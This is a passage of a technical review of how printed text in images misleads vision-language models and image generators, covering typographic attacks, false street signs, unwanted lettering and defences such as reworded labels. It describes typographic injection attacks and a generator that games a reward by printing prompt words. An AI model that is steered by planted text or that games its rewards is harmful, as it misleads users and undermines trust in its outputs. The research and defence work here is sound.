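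If a photograph shows a mug with the word "bowl" written on it, the right answer to "What does it say?" is "bowl", and the right answer to "Which object is shown, whatever is written?" is "mug". The right answer to "What is this?" is less definite. "A bowl" would misidentify the object. "A mug" would do, but "a mug with the word 'bowl' written on it" is more useful because the user also learns about the conflict.

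Most tests require the model to choose between the object and the written word. Westerhoff and colleagues asked "What entity is depicted in the image?", offered the object and the word as options, and told the model to reply with one letter. This makes the answers easy to score, but it prevents a chat model from using one of its advantages over CLIP, the ability to mention both in its answer.

The writing on the mug is rendered text, so it reaches the language model only through the vectors that represent the picture. If the user types "This is a bowl" into the prompt, those words go straight to the language model. *Words or Vision* (2025) examines misleading text supplied alongside the picture and finds that models tend to favour it over what the picture shows. MMCD, one of the benchmarks described in *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), similarly pairs pictures of simple coloured shapes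 with false captions. We can't infer from such results how a model will treat the word on the mug, because an encoder can blur or lose rendered text but not typed text, and a user who types a claim may know something that the picture doesn't show.

### Misleading words in four kinds of question

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues published TypoD, a dataset for testing how printed words affect chat models. It covers four tasks: naming an object, giving an object's colour, counting objects and answering questions that need everyday knowledge. They printed a wrong answer on each picture, such as another object's name or a different number. The model had to choose an answer from a list and reply with its letter.

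The researchers first varied the word's size, opacity, colour and position, then used the most effective combination: large, fully opaque white letters slightly above and to the left of the centre. The results therefore reflect a strong attack, but weaker ones also worked. Letters only 6 pixels high lowered object-naming accuracy by 11 points.

The table shows accuracy in percent for two open chat models on the smaller version of the dataset, which has 1,570 pictures.

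| Task | LLaVA-1.5, no added word | LLaVA-1.5, wrong word | InstructBLIP, no added word | InstructBLIP, wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 97.8 | 35.6 | 97.8 | 66.4 |
| Giving a colour | 89.5 | 59.5 | 86.8 | 59.5 |
| Counting | 74.4 | 40.0 | 84.2 | 58.4 |
| Everyday knowledge | 88.3 | 45.7 | 83.3 | 59.4 |

The average drop was 42.3 points for LLaVA and 27.1 for InstructBLIP. On the larger version, with 20,000 pictures, averaging the four tasks gives drops of about 34 points for LLaVA and 31 for InstructBLIP. The paper's overall figures for that version are slightly lower (32.4 and 28.5) and don't match its results for the separate tasks.

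The colour and counting results show that the effect isn't limited to names. The word "red" on a picture of a chair can change a model's answer about the chair's colour, even though "red" doesn't name an object that CLIP could confuse with the chair. Both models are now old, and the best commercial models in the later sticky-note test lost only a few points. These figures show how weak early chat models were, but they are a poor estimate of how a current one would perform.

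### Putting the question in the picture

In TypoD, the question is in the text prompt. Zhao and colleagues instead put the question in the picture, above a colour word in conflicting ink, as in a Stroop test. The text prompt was only "Please answer the question in the picture". All 16 models then answered with the written colour more often than when the question was in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues estimate that moving the question multiplied the odds of that answer by 9.9.

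Moving the question from the typed prompt into the picture changes several things at once. The typed prompt no longer mentions colour, so the language model has to recover the task from the same picture vectors that carry the misleading word. It must read the first line of text in the picture to find the question, and may then take the second line as the answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors to the visual form of the text, which they call a "super-stimulus", but their design can't separate that effect from the effect of removing the typed instruction. Typing the question while also leaving it in the picture would help separate the two. If errors then fell to the level of the typed version, the missing instruction would be the main cause.

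The models also failed in different ways. When the question was typed, Qianfan-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B each named the ink correctly in 21 of the easier pictures. With the question in the picture, Qianfan-VL-8B gave the written colour for 76% of its 21 pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the written colour for only 24% of its 21 and some other wrong answer for 71%, so moving the question seems to have made the task harder for it in general. Part of the problem may be that "the text" could now mean the question itself, which was black.

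To reduce the effect of unusual colour names such as "denim", Zhao and colleagues grouped the 59 colours into 11 basic ones and kept only pictures whose word and ink colour fell in different groups. Average accuracy rose from 6.3% to 38.4%, while the share of answers that followed the word rose slightly, from 19.0% to 21.6%. A poor colour vocabulary therefore explains many of the errors, but not those where the model followed the word. The 19.0% is hard to reconcile with the main results table, where the models followed the word about half the time. The regrouped analysis may include pictures with flipped or masked words.

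Zhao and colleagues also tried adding a typed sentence naming a colour, such as "A statue is bronze", before the request. Several open models gave exactly the same answers with and without it. DeepSeek-VL2, for instance, followed the word in the picture 62.5% of the time either way. Typed text and text in an image can therefore affect the same model very differently, although the researchers don't know why the typed sentence made no difference.

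### Pictures with two layers of text

Two pieces of writing in the same place can also conflict. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Decoy Font, a typeface that draws one letter in thin, sharp lines and another in soft shading at the same position. In one picture, the lines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

The researchers made 300 such pictures and showed them at two sizes, 512 by 512 and 64 by 64 pixels. Ten people wrote down all the text they could read, with two assigned to each picture. The six models were GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. One prompt asked for all the text in the picture. The guided prompt explained that there were two layers, described how each was drawn and told the model to read them in turn.

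The table shows the percentage of texts transcribed without error. For the models, it gives the range from the lowest to the highest score.

| Size and layer | People | Models, simple prompt | Models, guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 pixels, sharp lines | 99.7 | 80.3–98.7 | 94.0–99.7 |
| 512 pixels, soft shading | 96.3 | 0 | 0–1.0 |
| 64 pixels, sharp lines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 pixels, soft shading | 98.7 | 93.7–100 | 95.0–100 |

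People read both layers correctly in 96.0% of the large pictures. The models almost never read the shaded layer in those pictures, even when the prompt told them where to look, but in the small pictures they read it as well as people did. Shrinking a picture merges each block of about 8 by 8 pixels into one pixel, which removes the thin lines and leaves the broad shading. The models can therefore recognise the shaded letters, but not when the thin lines are present.

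The guided prompt made some models report more text. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from an average of 1.09 texts per large picture to 1.99, but it never transcribed the shaded text correctly. Most of the extra texts across the models were unrelated to the shading. Some contained a few of the right letters, which the model had completed with a plausible guess, so at least a weak signal from the shading must have reached the output. An invented second text is worse for users than a missing one, because it suggests that the model has read both layers.

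The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Participants had no time limit and could move closer to or further from the screen, which changes how visible the two layers are. The same people saw both sizes, so seeing the small picture may have helped some of them read the large one. All the pictures also used a single style of lettering. Even so, the gap between 96% and 1% is too large for these weaknesses to explain fully.

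Neither layer shows an object, so the study doesn't test whether a model would call the mug a bowl. It does show that models can read one signal confidently and accurately while missing another that people see easily. İncidelen and colleagues point out that stamps, watermarks and archival documents can also have overlapping text.

### Street signs that name another place

*SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent test of text against the rest of a scene. It tested 20 chat models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on working out where a photograph was taken. The clues include signs, buildings, roads and plants. In one photograph, taken in Holland, Michigan, the name on a sign could suggest the Netherlands, but the surroundings suggest North America.

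Li and colleagues used an image-editing model to make four altered versions of each of 5,111 photographs. In one version, it removed up to three pieces of text. In the others, it replaced that text with something that fitted the place, unrelated text in another language or script, or the name of a place on another continent. Each model tested had to give the coordinates of the place shown without writing out any reasoning.

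If an answer is d kilometres from the true location, its score is

100·exp(−0.005d)

An exact answer scores 100, one that is 138 kilometres off scores about 50, and one that is 1,000 kilometres off scores less than 1. The last column of the table gives the share of answers within 50 kilometres of the place named on the false sign. It covers only the photographs for which a map service could locate that place, a third of the total.

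| Model | Original signs | Signs removed | False place names | Answers near the false place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0 | 50.2 | 44.4 | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.9 | 49.2 | 43.8 | 6.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 61.0 | 49.0 | 39.0 | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.3 | 32.0 | 25.9 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 38.9 | 34.2 | 29.0 | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 42.8 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 16.9% |
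| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5 | 20.7 | 12.8 | 20.1% |

All 20 models did better with the original signs than with no signs, and all did worse with false place names than with no signs. Replacing the original signs with false ones raised the median error from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. This comparison overstates the harm done by false text, because the edit also removes a useful sign. Of the 17.2-point drop in average score, 9.4 points came from removing the original text and 7.8 from adding the false names.

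The unrelated text did almost as much harm as the false place names, but this effect is hard to interpret because a shop sign in another language or script is itself a clue to the wrong country. The text that fitted the place reduced the average error by 379 kilometres compared with no text, so the models respond to what the words suggest about the place, not just to their presence.

The models seem to switch from the visible evidence to the written name in some photographs, rather than adjust their answers slightly in all of them. Depending on the model, the false name brought the answer closer to the false place in only 45% to 61% of the photographs. The average shift towards that place was still 343 to 1,926 kilometres, so much of the effect comes from a limited number of very large jumps.

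These are the most recent results in this report on text that conflicts with a scene, but neither this study nor the test with two layers of text includes the strongest models available in October 2026. Neither study tested whether models can name an object that carries a false label, so we don't know how often the newest models would misidentify the mug.

### Three possible causes

When a chat model calls the mug a bowl, the error may come from the question, the encoder or the language model. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, note that it remains unclear how and where this interference occurs. But the possible causes lead to different predictions, which the table lists for the mug.

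| Cause | Answer to "What is this?" | Answer to "Which object is shown, whatever is written?" | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | "Bowl", or both | "Mug" | A clearer question |
| The encoder loses the object | "Bowl" | "Bowl", or a guess | A different encoder |
| The language model gives text too much weight | "Bowl" | "Bowl" or "mug", depending on the model | A larger or differently trained language model |

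All three causes predict the same answer to "What does it say?", so that question only checks that the model can read the word.

A comparison with a second picture makes the test stricter. Let H be the vectors that the language model receives from the picture, and q the question. The probability of an answer is then

P(answer | H, q)

If a mug labelled "bowl" and a bowl labelled "bowl" produced the same H, no language model could tell them apart, whatever the question. A model that reliably answers correctly for both pictures, with at least one wording of the question, must therefore have received information about the object. The bowl is a necessary control because a model that had learned to avoid the written word would name the mug correctly without using information about the object, but would fail on the bowl.

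### Whether the question is ambiguous

Ambiguity is a good explanation for some of the colour-word errors described earlier, but it explains much less of the TypoD results. Someone who asks for the colour of a chair or the number of birds in a photograph is not asking about the text printed across it, yet LLaVA's accuracy fell by 30 points on colours and by 34 on counting.

Cheng and colleagues also reworded the task for LLaVA, telling it to focus on visual aspects such as colours and shapes while still requiring a direct answer. The average drop across the four tasks shrank by about a quarter, from 42.3 to 31.6 points. Ambiguity about the task may explain even less of the effect than that, because the instruction can also help a model that understands the task but gives text too much weight.

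Rewording also does little for a related error, in which a model answers from general knowledge instead of the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests with pairs of pictures, one normal and one edited to show an unusual number of parts, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures, but in 131 of those cases it gave the same number for the edited version. Changing "How many legs does this animal have?" to "Count the legs of this animal" produced the same failure in 120 of 132 cases. These pictures contain no misleading words, so they are only indirect evidence about conflicts between text and image, but the results show that a model can follow the wrong source of information even when the question is clear.

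The guided prompt for the two-layer pictures was even harder to misunderstand, because it described both layers and the order in which to read them. The models still missed one of the layers.

### Whether the encoder loses the object

Cheng and colleagues found that changing the prompt's wording often let LLaVA identify objects it had missed. When they asked it to describe the visual details before answering, the average drop fell to between 18.2 and 24.1 points, depending on the exact instructions. The best version removed 57% of the original effect. No wording could recover an object that the encoder had lost, so in most of the pictures that had misled LLaVA, the encoder's vectors probably still contained the evidence it needed.

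They also tested CLIP itself on 500 ImageNet photographs. Adding labels that mention the lettering, as they did in the cat test, improved the accuracy of two CLIP encoders by 30% and 58%. The classifiers that Hufe and colleagues trained on CLIP's internal states, and the projection by Materzyńska and colleagues, also suggest that the encoder keeps information about both the written words and the visible objects.

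Cheng and colleagues explain their results by saying that the lettering draws the encoder's attention away from the object and a more informative prompt draws it back. The second part can't be literally true of CLIP or LLaVA, because their image encoders process the picture without access to the prompt. The heat maps that support this account show which areas of a picture matter most for a given output, so they can change with the prompt's wording even though the encoder does exactly the same thing each time. A better prompt must work by changing how the language model uses the encoder's vectors.

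Other designs give the encoder the user's question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that can represent either the pictured object or the word printed on it, depending on the instruction. In a test on ImageNet photographs with a false class name in the middle, the encoder was more robust when instructed to ignore the text. Because its vectors can change with the instruction, a single set doesn't have to capture everything in the image.

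Replacing the encoder is the most direct test of its role. Westerhoff and colleagues did this with LLaVA and found no clear gain. Editing the attention heads of the encoders in newer chat models helped only slightly. Both results suggest that the encoder is not the main cause, but the evidence is weak because the new encoder also lowered LLaVA's overall performance.

The two-layer pictures give the strongest evidence that the models lose visual information. The models could read the shaded text when it stood alone, but when it lay under a second layer, even a clear question didn't help. Some answers contained a few correct letters, which suggests that the loss was incomplete. Because all six models are closed, the researchers couldn't examine the picture vectors to see how much of the shaded text they contained. The problem could also be specific to faint patterns under sharp ones, and may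 not extend to a mug next to a handwritten word, which is much easier to see.

### Whether the language model gives text too much weight

The remaining possibility is that the language model receives evidence of both the mug and the word, and bases its answer on the word. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examined a similar failure using pictures of objects with unusual features, such as an unexpected colour. It found that the models' internal states clearly contained what the picture showed, even when the models gave the usual answer. The competing answer in that study came from the model's training, not from words in the picture, so the same experiment would still be worth doing with a labelled mug.

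If the language model is at fault, a better one should help. In the sticky-note test, the LLaVA model with the largest language model chose the object far more often than the smaller ones with the same encoder. *Arbitration Failure* reports a similar trend in the colour test, where the visual answer scored above the usual one for 58% of the pictures in the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 and 87% in the 26-billion-parameter version. Larger versions may also have better encoders or training data, and only the LLaVA comparison holds the encoder fixed.

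In the street-sign tests, by contrast, the larger model was misled more often. The Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters located photographs with their original signs better than the one with 30 billion, but did worse when the signs showed false place names. Its guesses also fell near the false place more often, in 16.9% of cases against 9.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn strong associations with place names from text, which can outweigh less direct visual clues. A larger model may have learned more of these associations, which would make it more likely to follow a false sign. Size could therefore be a disadvantage with street scenes, where the visual clues are subtle, even if it helps with an easily recognised object such as a mug.

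Li and colleagues also tested whether two older models could detect the conflict. They asked each model to list the visual and textual clues, judge whether the clues agreed and then give a location. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported a conflict in only 14.2% of the photographs with false place names, and GPT-4o mini in 32.8%. GPT-4o mini detected more conflicts but scored much lower on finding the location (15.1 compared with 38.3). On another question, about the country, the two models followed the false text in 37.7% and 56.8% of cases, although the prompt asked them to consider the scene and the text separately.

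Zhao and colleagues give an example of the same gap between detecting a conflict and resolving it. Shown a partly masked colour word, a version of Gemini 3 Flash identified the task as a Stroop test in its written reasoning but still gave a wrong answer influenced by the word. This is a single selected case, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

For LLaVA, the evidence suggests that the language model is the main source of the errors. Rewording the prompt corrects too many answers for the encoder to be the main cause, and the errors also occur on unambiguous questions. A language model may give text too much weight because it learned from pictures in which the writing was nearly always reliable. For the commercial models of 2026, researchers outside the companies can see only the answers, so they can't tell how much of the visual evidence reached the language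 model.

### When the text is the better evidence

Following the text is often right. A label is the best evidence of what is in a sealed tin, or of whether a jar of white powder holds salt or sugar. But the more useful the text normally is, the more a false version can mislead. In SIGNPOST-Bench, photographs whose signs named a specific place were the easiest to locate, with an average score of 59.7, but their scores also fell the most, by 25.1 points, when the signs were false.

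The mug shows how an ideal observer would weigh the two. Suppose that mugs and bowls are equally common, and that the shape and the writing are independent clues. The odds that the object is a mug are then

(odds from the shape) × (odds from the word)

Suppose a photograph shows an object with the word "bowl" written on it, and a clear view of its handle makes a mug 1,000 times as likely as a bowl (all numbers here are invented). If the word "bowl" is 50 times as likely to appear on a bowl as on a mug in everyday pictures, the combined odds are 1,000 to 50, or 20 to 1, in favour of a mug. If the photograph is dark and the handle is hidden, the shape might favour a mug by only 5 to 1. The combined odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of a bowl, so "bowl" is the better answer.

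In a test where every label is false, the word "bowl" proves that the object isn't a bowl, but one picture doesn't show a model whether it is in such a test. Its errors on dark or ambiguous pictures may reflect reasonable trust in labels, but its errors on clearly visible objects are failures, because even a fairly trustworthy label shouldn't outweigh a clear view of a mug.

A model that ignored all writing would score well on most of the tests in this section, but it would be of little use for reading a menu or a medicine bottle. *Read or Ignore?* (2025), which introduced RIO-Bench, therefore tests object recognition and reading on the same scenes, with and without misleading words. Neither strong chat models nor existing defences balanced the two. The chat models could read but relied too much on the text, while the defences gained robustness by making models less sensitive to text.

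The picture can also be less reliable than the text. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), a study of misleading text outside the picture, warns that always preferring visual evidence could do harm when an image is unclear or deceptive. It suggests that a model could instead point out the conflict, ask the user what they mean, decline to answer, or combine the evidence according to its reliability. A test that accepts only "(a)" or "(b)" gives no credit for the first three responses.

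## Prompt words that appear as lettering in generated images

Image generators can draw words from the prompt as lettering in the picture. A generator asked for "peas" may draw peas and also the letters "peas". This is the reverse of the error a chat model makes when it calls a mug a bowl because of the mug's label. Materzyńska and colleagues found such lettering in pictures made with the help of CLIP, where the cause is fairly clear. The cause is harder to trace in diffusion models, which most recent generators use.

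### Steering a generator with CLIP

CLIP can't draw, but a program can use its similarity score to steer a generator. Materzyńska and colleagues used VQGAN, a network that turns a grid of codes into a picture. The program works in a loop:

1. It picks a random code z, and VQGAN turns the code into a picture G(z).
2. CLIP embeds the picture, and the program computes the picture's cosine similarity with the prompt.
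3. The program calculates how small changes to the code would change that similarity.
4. It adjusts the code slightly in the direction that raises the similarity, makes a new picture and repeats the process.

If f is the image encoder, g the prompt's embedding and η the size of each step, the loop computes

s(z) = cos(f(G(z)), g)

z ← z + η·∂s/∂z

This score doesn't specify how the picture should match the prompt. As with the apple and the "iPod" note, we can think of the similarity as the sum of a visual term and a reading term. Round green shapes raise the visual term and letter-like strokes raise the reading term, so the loop strengthens both. Suppose that a picture of peas scores 0.28, the word alone 0.27 and the two together 0.33 (invented numbers). Drawing the word then raises the score even when the peas are already there, and the word alone scores nearly as well as the peas. CLIP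 probably learned to score pictures this way from parrot captions.

### Counting the letters

To measure the effect, Materzyńska and colleagues generated pictures for 1,000 English words and 1,000 strings of random letters. They used plain CLIP and their two projections of CLIP's embeddings, "learn to spell", which keeps mainly the written part, and "forget to spell", which keeps mainly the visual part. With a projection, the program compares the projected embeddings in step 2, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

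They then ran OCR software on the generated images. They counted an image as containing text if a detected word covered more than 10% of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt. Because the software works independently of CLIP, it is a fairer measure than CLIP's own score would be.

The detection rate with "learn to spell" was 25.43% above plain CLIP and 54.92% above "forget to spell". If these are percentage points, which the paper doesn't specify, plain CLIP was about 29 points above "forget to spell" and so must have produced detectable text in at least 29% of its pictures. The detection rule could count some accidental matches, since two shared letters are weak evidence in a long word, but it also ignores small lettering.

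Images generated with plain CLIP contained letters more often for nonsense strings than for real words. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that this happens because a nonsense string has no visual meaning. No object raises the visual term of the score for "vfnpcd", so drawing the letters is the main way left to raise the similarity. The three versions also differed less in detection rate for nonsense strings than for real words.

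Some pictures made with "forget to spell" still had a writing-like texture that resembled Asian scripts more than Latin letters. One likely reason is that the projection learned to discard writing by training on Latin-alphabet examples, so strokes that resemble other scripts could still affect the score. The detection rule misses this texture because it requires letters from the prompt. The low count for "forget to spell" therefore shows that the projection removed most of the prompt's spelling, but not that it removed everything that looks like text.

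### Unwanted lettering in diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide every step. CLIP usually doesn't score the image along the way, so the loop described above can't explain the lettering.

Image generators sometimes add unwanted text to pictures. *StepX-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Stable Diffusion received a prompt for a photo of a human. Some pictures contained prominent text, and some had text instead of a person. About 23.7% of the pictures were judged unacceptable. This figure comes from a single prompt, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

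In a much broader count, Wang and colleagues selected 1,633 of 2,048 prompts in a standard test set, keeping those that gave no reason to expect text. They generated three pictures for each prompt, or 4,899 per model. They ran OCR on every picture and counted how often the detected text repeated part of the prompt.

Researchers compared the base models Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev with post-trained versions, which had been trained further to score higher on automatic measures called rewards. The rewards covered object placement, the accuracy of requested text and people's preferences. DiffusionOPD and Flow-OPD are methods for combining several such improvements in one model.

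| Model | Pictures with any text | Pictures repeating prompt words |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, base | 166 (3.4%) | 21 (0.4%) |
| With Flow-OPD | 238 (4.9%) | 66 (1.3%) |
| With DiffusionOPD | 699 (14.3%) | 218 (4.4%) |
| FLUX.1-dev, base | 177 (3.6%) | 8 (0.2%) |
| With Flow-OPD | 276 (5.6%) | 54 (1.1%) |
| With DiffusionOPD | 266 (5.4%) | 44 (0.9%) |

Both base models rarely added unrequested lettering that repeated the prompt, and post-training made it several times more common. With DiffusionOPD, the count for Stable Diffusion rose tenfold. The intended skill, rendering words that the prompt did ask for, improved much less, from 126 to 159 of 282 pictures.

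These rates are not comparable with those for CLIP-guided generation. Wang and colleagues counted a repeat only if the lettering contained two neighbouring content words or six consecutive characters from the prompt. A picture of peas with only the word "peas" on it would not count. They also used the same OCR service that supplied the training reward. The base model may have drawn some lettering too malformed for this service to detect, so part of the increase may come from clearer letters rather than from more pictures with letters.

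### Captions, text encoders and rewards

Captions that repeat the words printed in an image could teach a diffusion model to render prompt words as lettering, just as they teach CLIP to read. Testing this would require training the same generator with and without such captions, which none of these studies did. The captions can't explain the increase after post-training, because the base model and its post-trained versions share their original training.

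CLIP's text encoder isn't a necessary cause either. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used FLUX.2-dev, whose text encoder is the language model Mistral Small 3.1. They trained it with rewards for people's preferences and for following the prompt, then examined 205 failures of the resulting model. Unrequested or garbled text was one of two recurring problems. In one example, a napkin had strings of letters on it although the prompt asked for no text. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't give a rate for all images.

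Better evidence points to training for accurate text as a cause. Wang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that sound like slogans or titles and used them to generate 400 pictures with each of six models, all compressed to produce a picture in four steps instead of forty. The table compares the models' scores for rendering requested text with how often they drew words from these prompts. The version labeled "Fine-tuned" was trained further on example pictures.

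| Four-step model | Score for requested text | Slogan pictures repeating prompt words |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.335 | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.725 | 61.0% |
| Flow-OPD | 0.751 | 67.5% |
| DiffusionOPD | 0.833 | 78.2% |
| StepX-OPD | 0.899 | 82.0% |
| StepX-OPD with averaged targets | 0.895 | 61.0% |

In the first five rows, the models that rendered requested text better also copied slogans more often. But a slogan is an ambiguous prompt, since someone who types "the dawn of a new day" may want a sunrise or a poster with those words. For another 100 prompts, which described scenes with nothing to write on, none of the six models repeated prompt words in any of 400 pictures. Whether models copy prompt words therefore depends heavily on the form of the prompt.

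Training for accurate text can't be the only cause, though, because FLUX.2-dev developed the problem without a separate reward for legible text. Ban and colleagues added such a reward when they trained another generator, Ideogram 4, and noticed no clear case of the model exploiting its rewards. They report no count, but their observation suggests that the preference reward can also be a cause.

A reward can create the same incentive during training that CLIP guidance creates while the model makes each picture. PickScore, the preference reward behind DiffusionOPD, is a fine-tuned CLIP model. If it scores pictures higher when they contain words from the prompt, training will encourage the generator to draw those words. Wang and colleagues cite an example from earlier work, in which a generator trained on scores from a vision-language model printed "sixx ttutttas" over a picture of eight turtles.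 This example shows that the failure can happen, but none of these studies measured how much of the increase came from the preference reward.

### Reducing unwanted lettering

The last row of the slogan table shows that a model can copy fewer prompt words and still render requested text well. StepX-OPD learns by imitating specialised models, called teachers. Its usual target is the direction in which a teacher would change the picture at one moment. The variant instead uses the average of the teacher's directions over a short path to the finished picture. Copying on slogans fell from 82.0% to 61.0%, while the score for requested text hardly changed.

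The benefit was much smaller on the standard prompts, where repeats fell from 94 to 84 of 4,899 pictures, a drop that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues tried the change in three training setups. Repeats fell in all three, but the number of pictures with any text rose in two.

Ban and colleagues changed the reward instead. They had a vision-language model check each training picture for unrequested garbled text. If r is the preference reward and v is 1 when the checker finds a problem and 0 otherwise, training uses

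r′ = r − v·max(r, 0)

If the checker finds unwanted text in a picture, the picture loses any positive reward, but the generator gains nothing extra for a picture without it. This veto prevents the generator from raising its reward just by satisfying the checker. When Ban and colleagues instead added the checker's verdict as an ordinary reward, an automatic judge preferred the trained model to the base model in 53% of comparisons, compared with 63% with the veto and 64% with no checker. Clean text was the reason for 9% of the model's wins with the veto and 3% without it, but these percentages don't measure how many pictures still had unwanted text.

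A negative prompt is a simpler option for users. Many diffusion models calculate two directions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerate the difference. With a negative prompt such as "text, letters", the second calculation uses those words:

v = v_neg + w·(v_prompt − v_neg)

A weight w above 1 moves the picture away from what the negative prompt describes. None of these studies measured how well this prevents lettering. Negative prompting also requires the second calculation, which Wang and colleagues switched off for FLUX.1-dev.

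Changes to attention layers might help too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, cite earlier work that traced text rendering to a small part of a generator's attention layers and controlled it there. That work concerns text rendering in general, so the method would still need testing on prompts that don't ask for text. Another approach is to correct the finished image. *Yuan* (2025) presents a system that finds and removes flaws, including inappropriate text.

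### Commercial generators told to leave text out

In *TangPoetryBench*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial generators with 320 classical Chinese poems. Each prompt contained the full poem, asked for a traditional Chinese painting and told the model not to render any text. They then checked the images for lines from the poem and for false or irrelevant characters. They didn't count artists' seals, which are part of the style.

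| Generator | Text from the poem | False or irrelevant characters | Share of 320 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-image-1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Google Nano Banana Pro | 2 | 0 | 0.6% |
| ByteDance Seedream 4.5 | 36 | 8 | 13.8% |
| Midjourney V7 | 2 | 71 | 22.8% |

Only the first column counts errors in which prompt words become lettering, and Seedream made 36 of those 40 errors. Midjourney nearly always invented characters instead. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two models need different remedies, because Seedream does not follow the instruction, while Midjourney produces false characters while generating the image.

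The test is demanding because traditional Chinese paintings often include calligraphy and the prompt supplies a poem to copy. Rates for ordinary prompts may be lower. Two commercial generators followed the instruction almost perfectly, but Hu and colleagues used a single prompt that always included it, so their results don't show how much it helped.

### When lettering changes the rest of the picture

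The opposite can also happen when a user asks for a sign with certain words on it. The generator may draw what the words describe as well as the words themselves, which Li and colleagues call rendered-text semantic leakage. In one FLUX.2-dev image, the requested text mentioned a bicycle and a tree, and both also appeared in the scene. As with the unwanted "peas", the generator failed to separate the words to be written from the words that describe the picture.

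To measure leakage, Li and colleagues located the lettering with OCR and blurred or covered it. They then used CLIP to compare the rest of the picture with the requested words. If r is the requested text and x the picture with its lettering hidden, the score is

sim(r, x) − average of sim(r, x′)

where each x′ is a picture from the same prompt with different words requested. Subtracting the average removes any similarity that comes from the rest of the prompt. A beach scene would match "sea water" whatever the sign said. They also had a vision-language model answer questions about whether the described thing was visible outside the text. Compared with human judgments, 97.4% of the cases it flagged were correct, and it found 82.1% of all real cases.

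Hiding the lettering is just as important in tests of image-to-image generation, in which a model makes a new picture from an existing one. *Not Just Text* (2024) tested whether words added to the input picture change the output. With models guided by CLIP, adding a word made the output more similar to that word, and adding "ignore text" to the prompt made almost no difference. Stable Diffusion 3 was less sensitive to the words. It takes in the picture through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, which it can do without connecting a written word with its meaning.

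*Not Just Text* measured this similarity with CLIP, which recognizes written words in images. If the model copied the word into the new picture, the score would therefore rise even if the rest of the scene stayed the same. The result shows that the word affected the output, but not whether the model drew what the word describes.

*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) varied the size, opacity and position of the added words and measured their effect with FID, a statistic that compares the features of two sets of images and rises as the sets become less alike. FID doesn't depend on CLIP's reading, but it counts any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the word. The paper also gives sample outputs from GPT-4 and Dreamina, another generator, for the instruction "ignore text in the image", but these examples can't show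 how often the instruction works.

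## Suppressing the effect by wording and learned prefixes

Telling a model to ignore text in an image is the easiest defence to apply, because it changes neither the model nor the image. CLIP doesn't follow instructions, but a user can get a similar effect by rewording the candidate labels.

### Labels that mention the writing

CLIP recognised a stingray with the words "tape player" on it once the labels mentioned the writing, as it did the cat with "dog" printed on it. Cheng and colleagues used labels such as "an image of a stingray with the word 'tape player' written on it". They compared two lists of labels on 500 photographs. The short list named only the object and the printed class, while the longer list added a second label for each that also mentioned the printed word. The added labels improved accuracy by 30% and 58%.

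We can see why this works if we again treat a similarity score as the sum of a visual term and a reading term. Suppose the photograph's visual term is 0.20 for "stingray" and 0.14 for "tape player", and its reading term is 0.01 for "stingray" and 0.10 for "tape player" (all invented numbers). With the short labels, "tape player" wins by 0.24 to 0.21. If both labels mention the written word, both get a reading term of 0.10, and "stingray" wins by 0.30 to 0.24 because only the visual terms differ. Real text embeddings don't add up this neatly.

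The photograph has the same embedding with either list, so a right answer with the longer list suggests that the embedding still contains evidence of the animal. Alternatively, CLIP might give a low score to the label for a tape player with the words "tape player" written on it, whatever the picture, because hardly any captions describe such an object. A test with real tape players labeled "tape player" could rule this out, but the 500 photographs all had wrong names on them.

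A user who doesn't know the misleading word in advance would need a label for every combination of class and word. With 1,000 classes, and their names as the possible words, that makes a million labels, which still wouldn't cover a word outside the list. OCR software could supply the word, but the defence would then fail whenever the software missed or misread it.

### A trained vector before the class name

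Defense-Prefix, by Azuma and Matsui, puts one extra token before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog", and doesn't require the user to guess the word. CLIP's text encoder first looks up a vector for each word. The [DP] token gets a new vector that doesn't correspond to any ordinary word. Training adjusts only this vector and leaves both of CLIP's encoders frozen.

Azuma and Matsui trained it on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, in four repeated steps:

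1. Take a photograph and make a copy with the name of a wrong class printed on it. The font, size, colour and position vary at random.
2. Choose one of 81 phrasings, such as "a sketch of a dog", and embed all 100 labels with and without the prefix.
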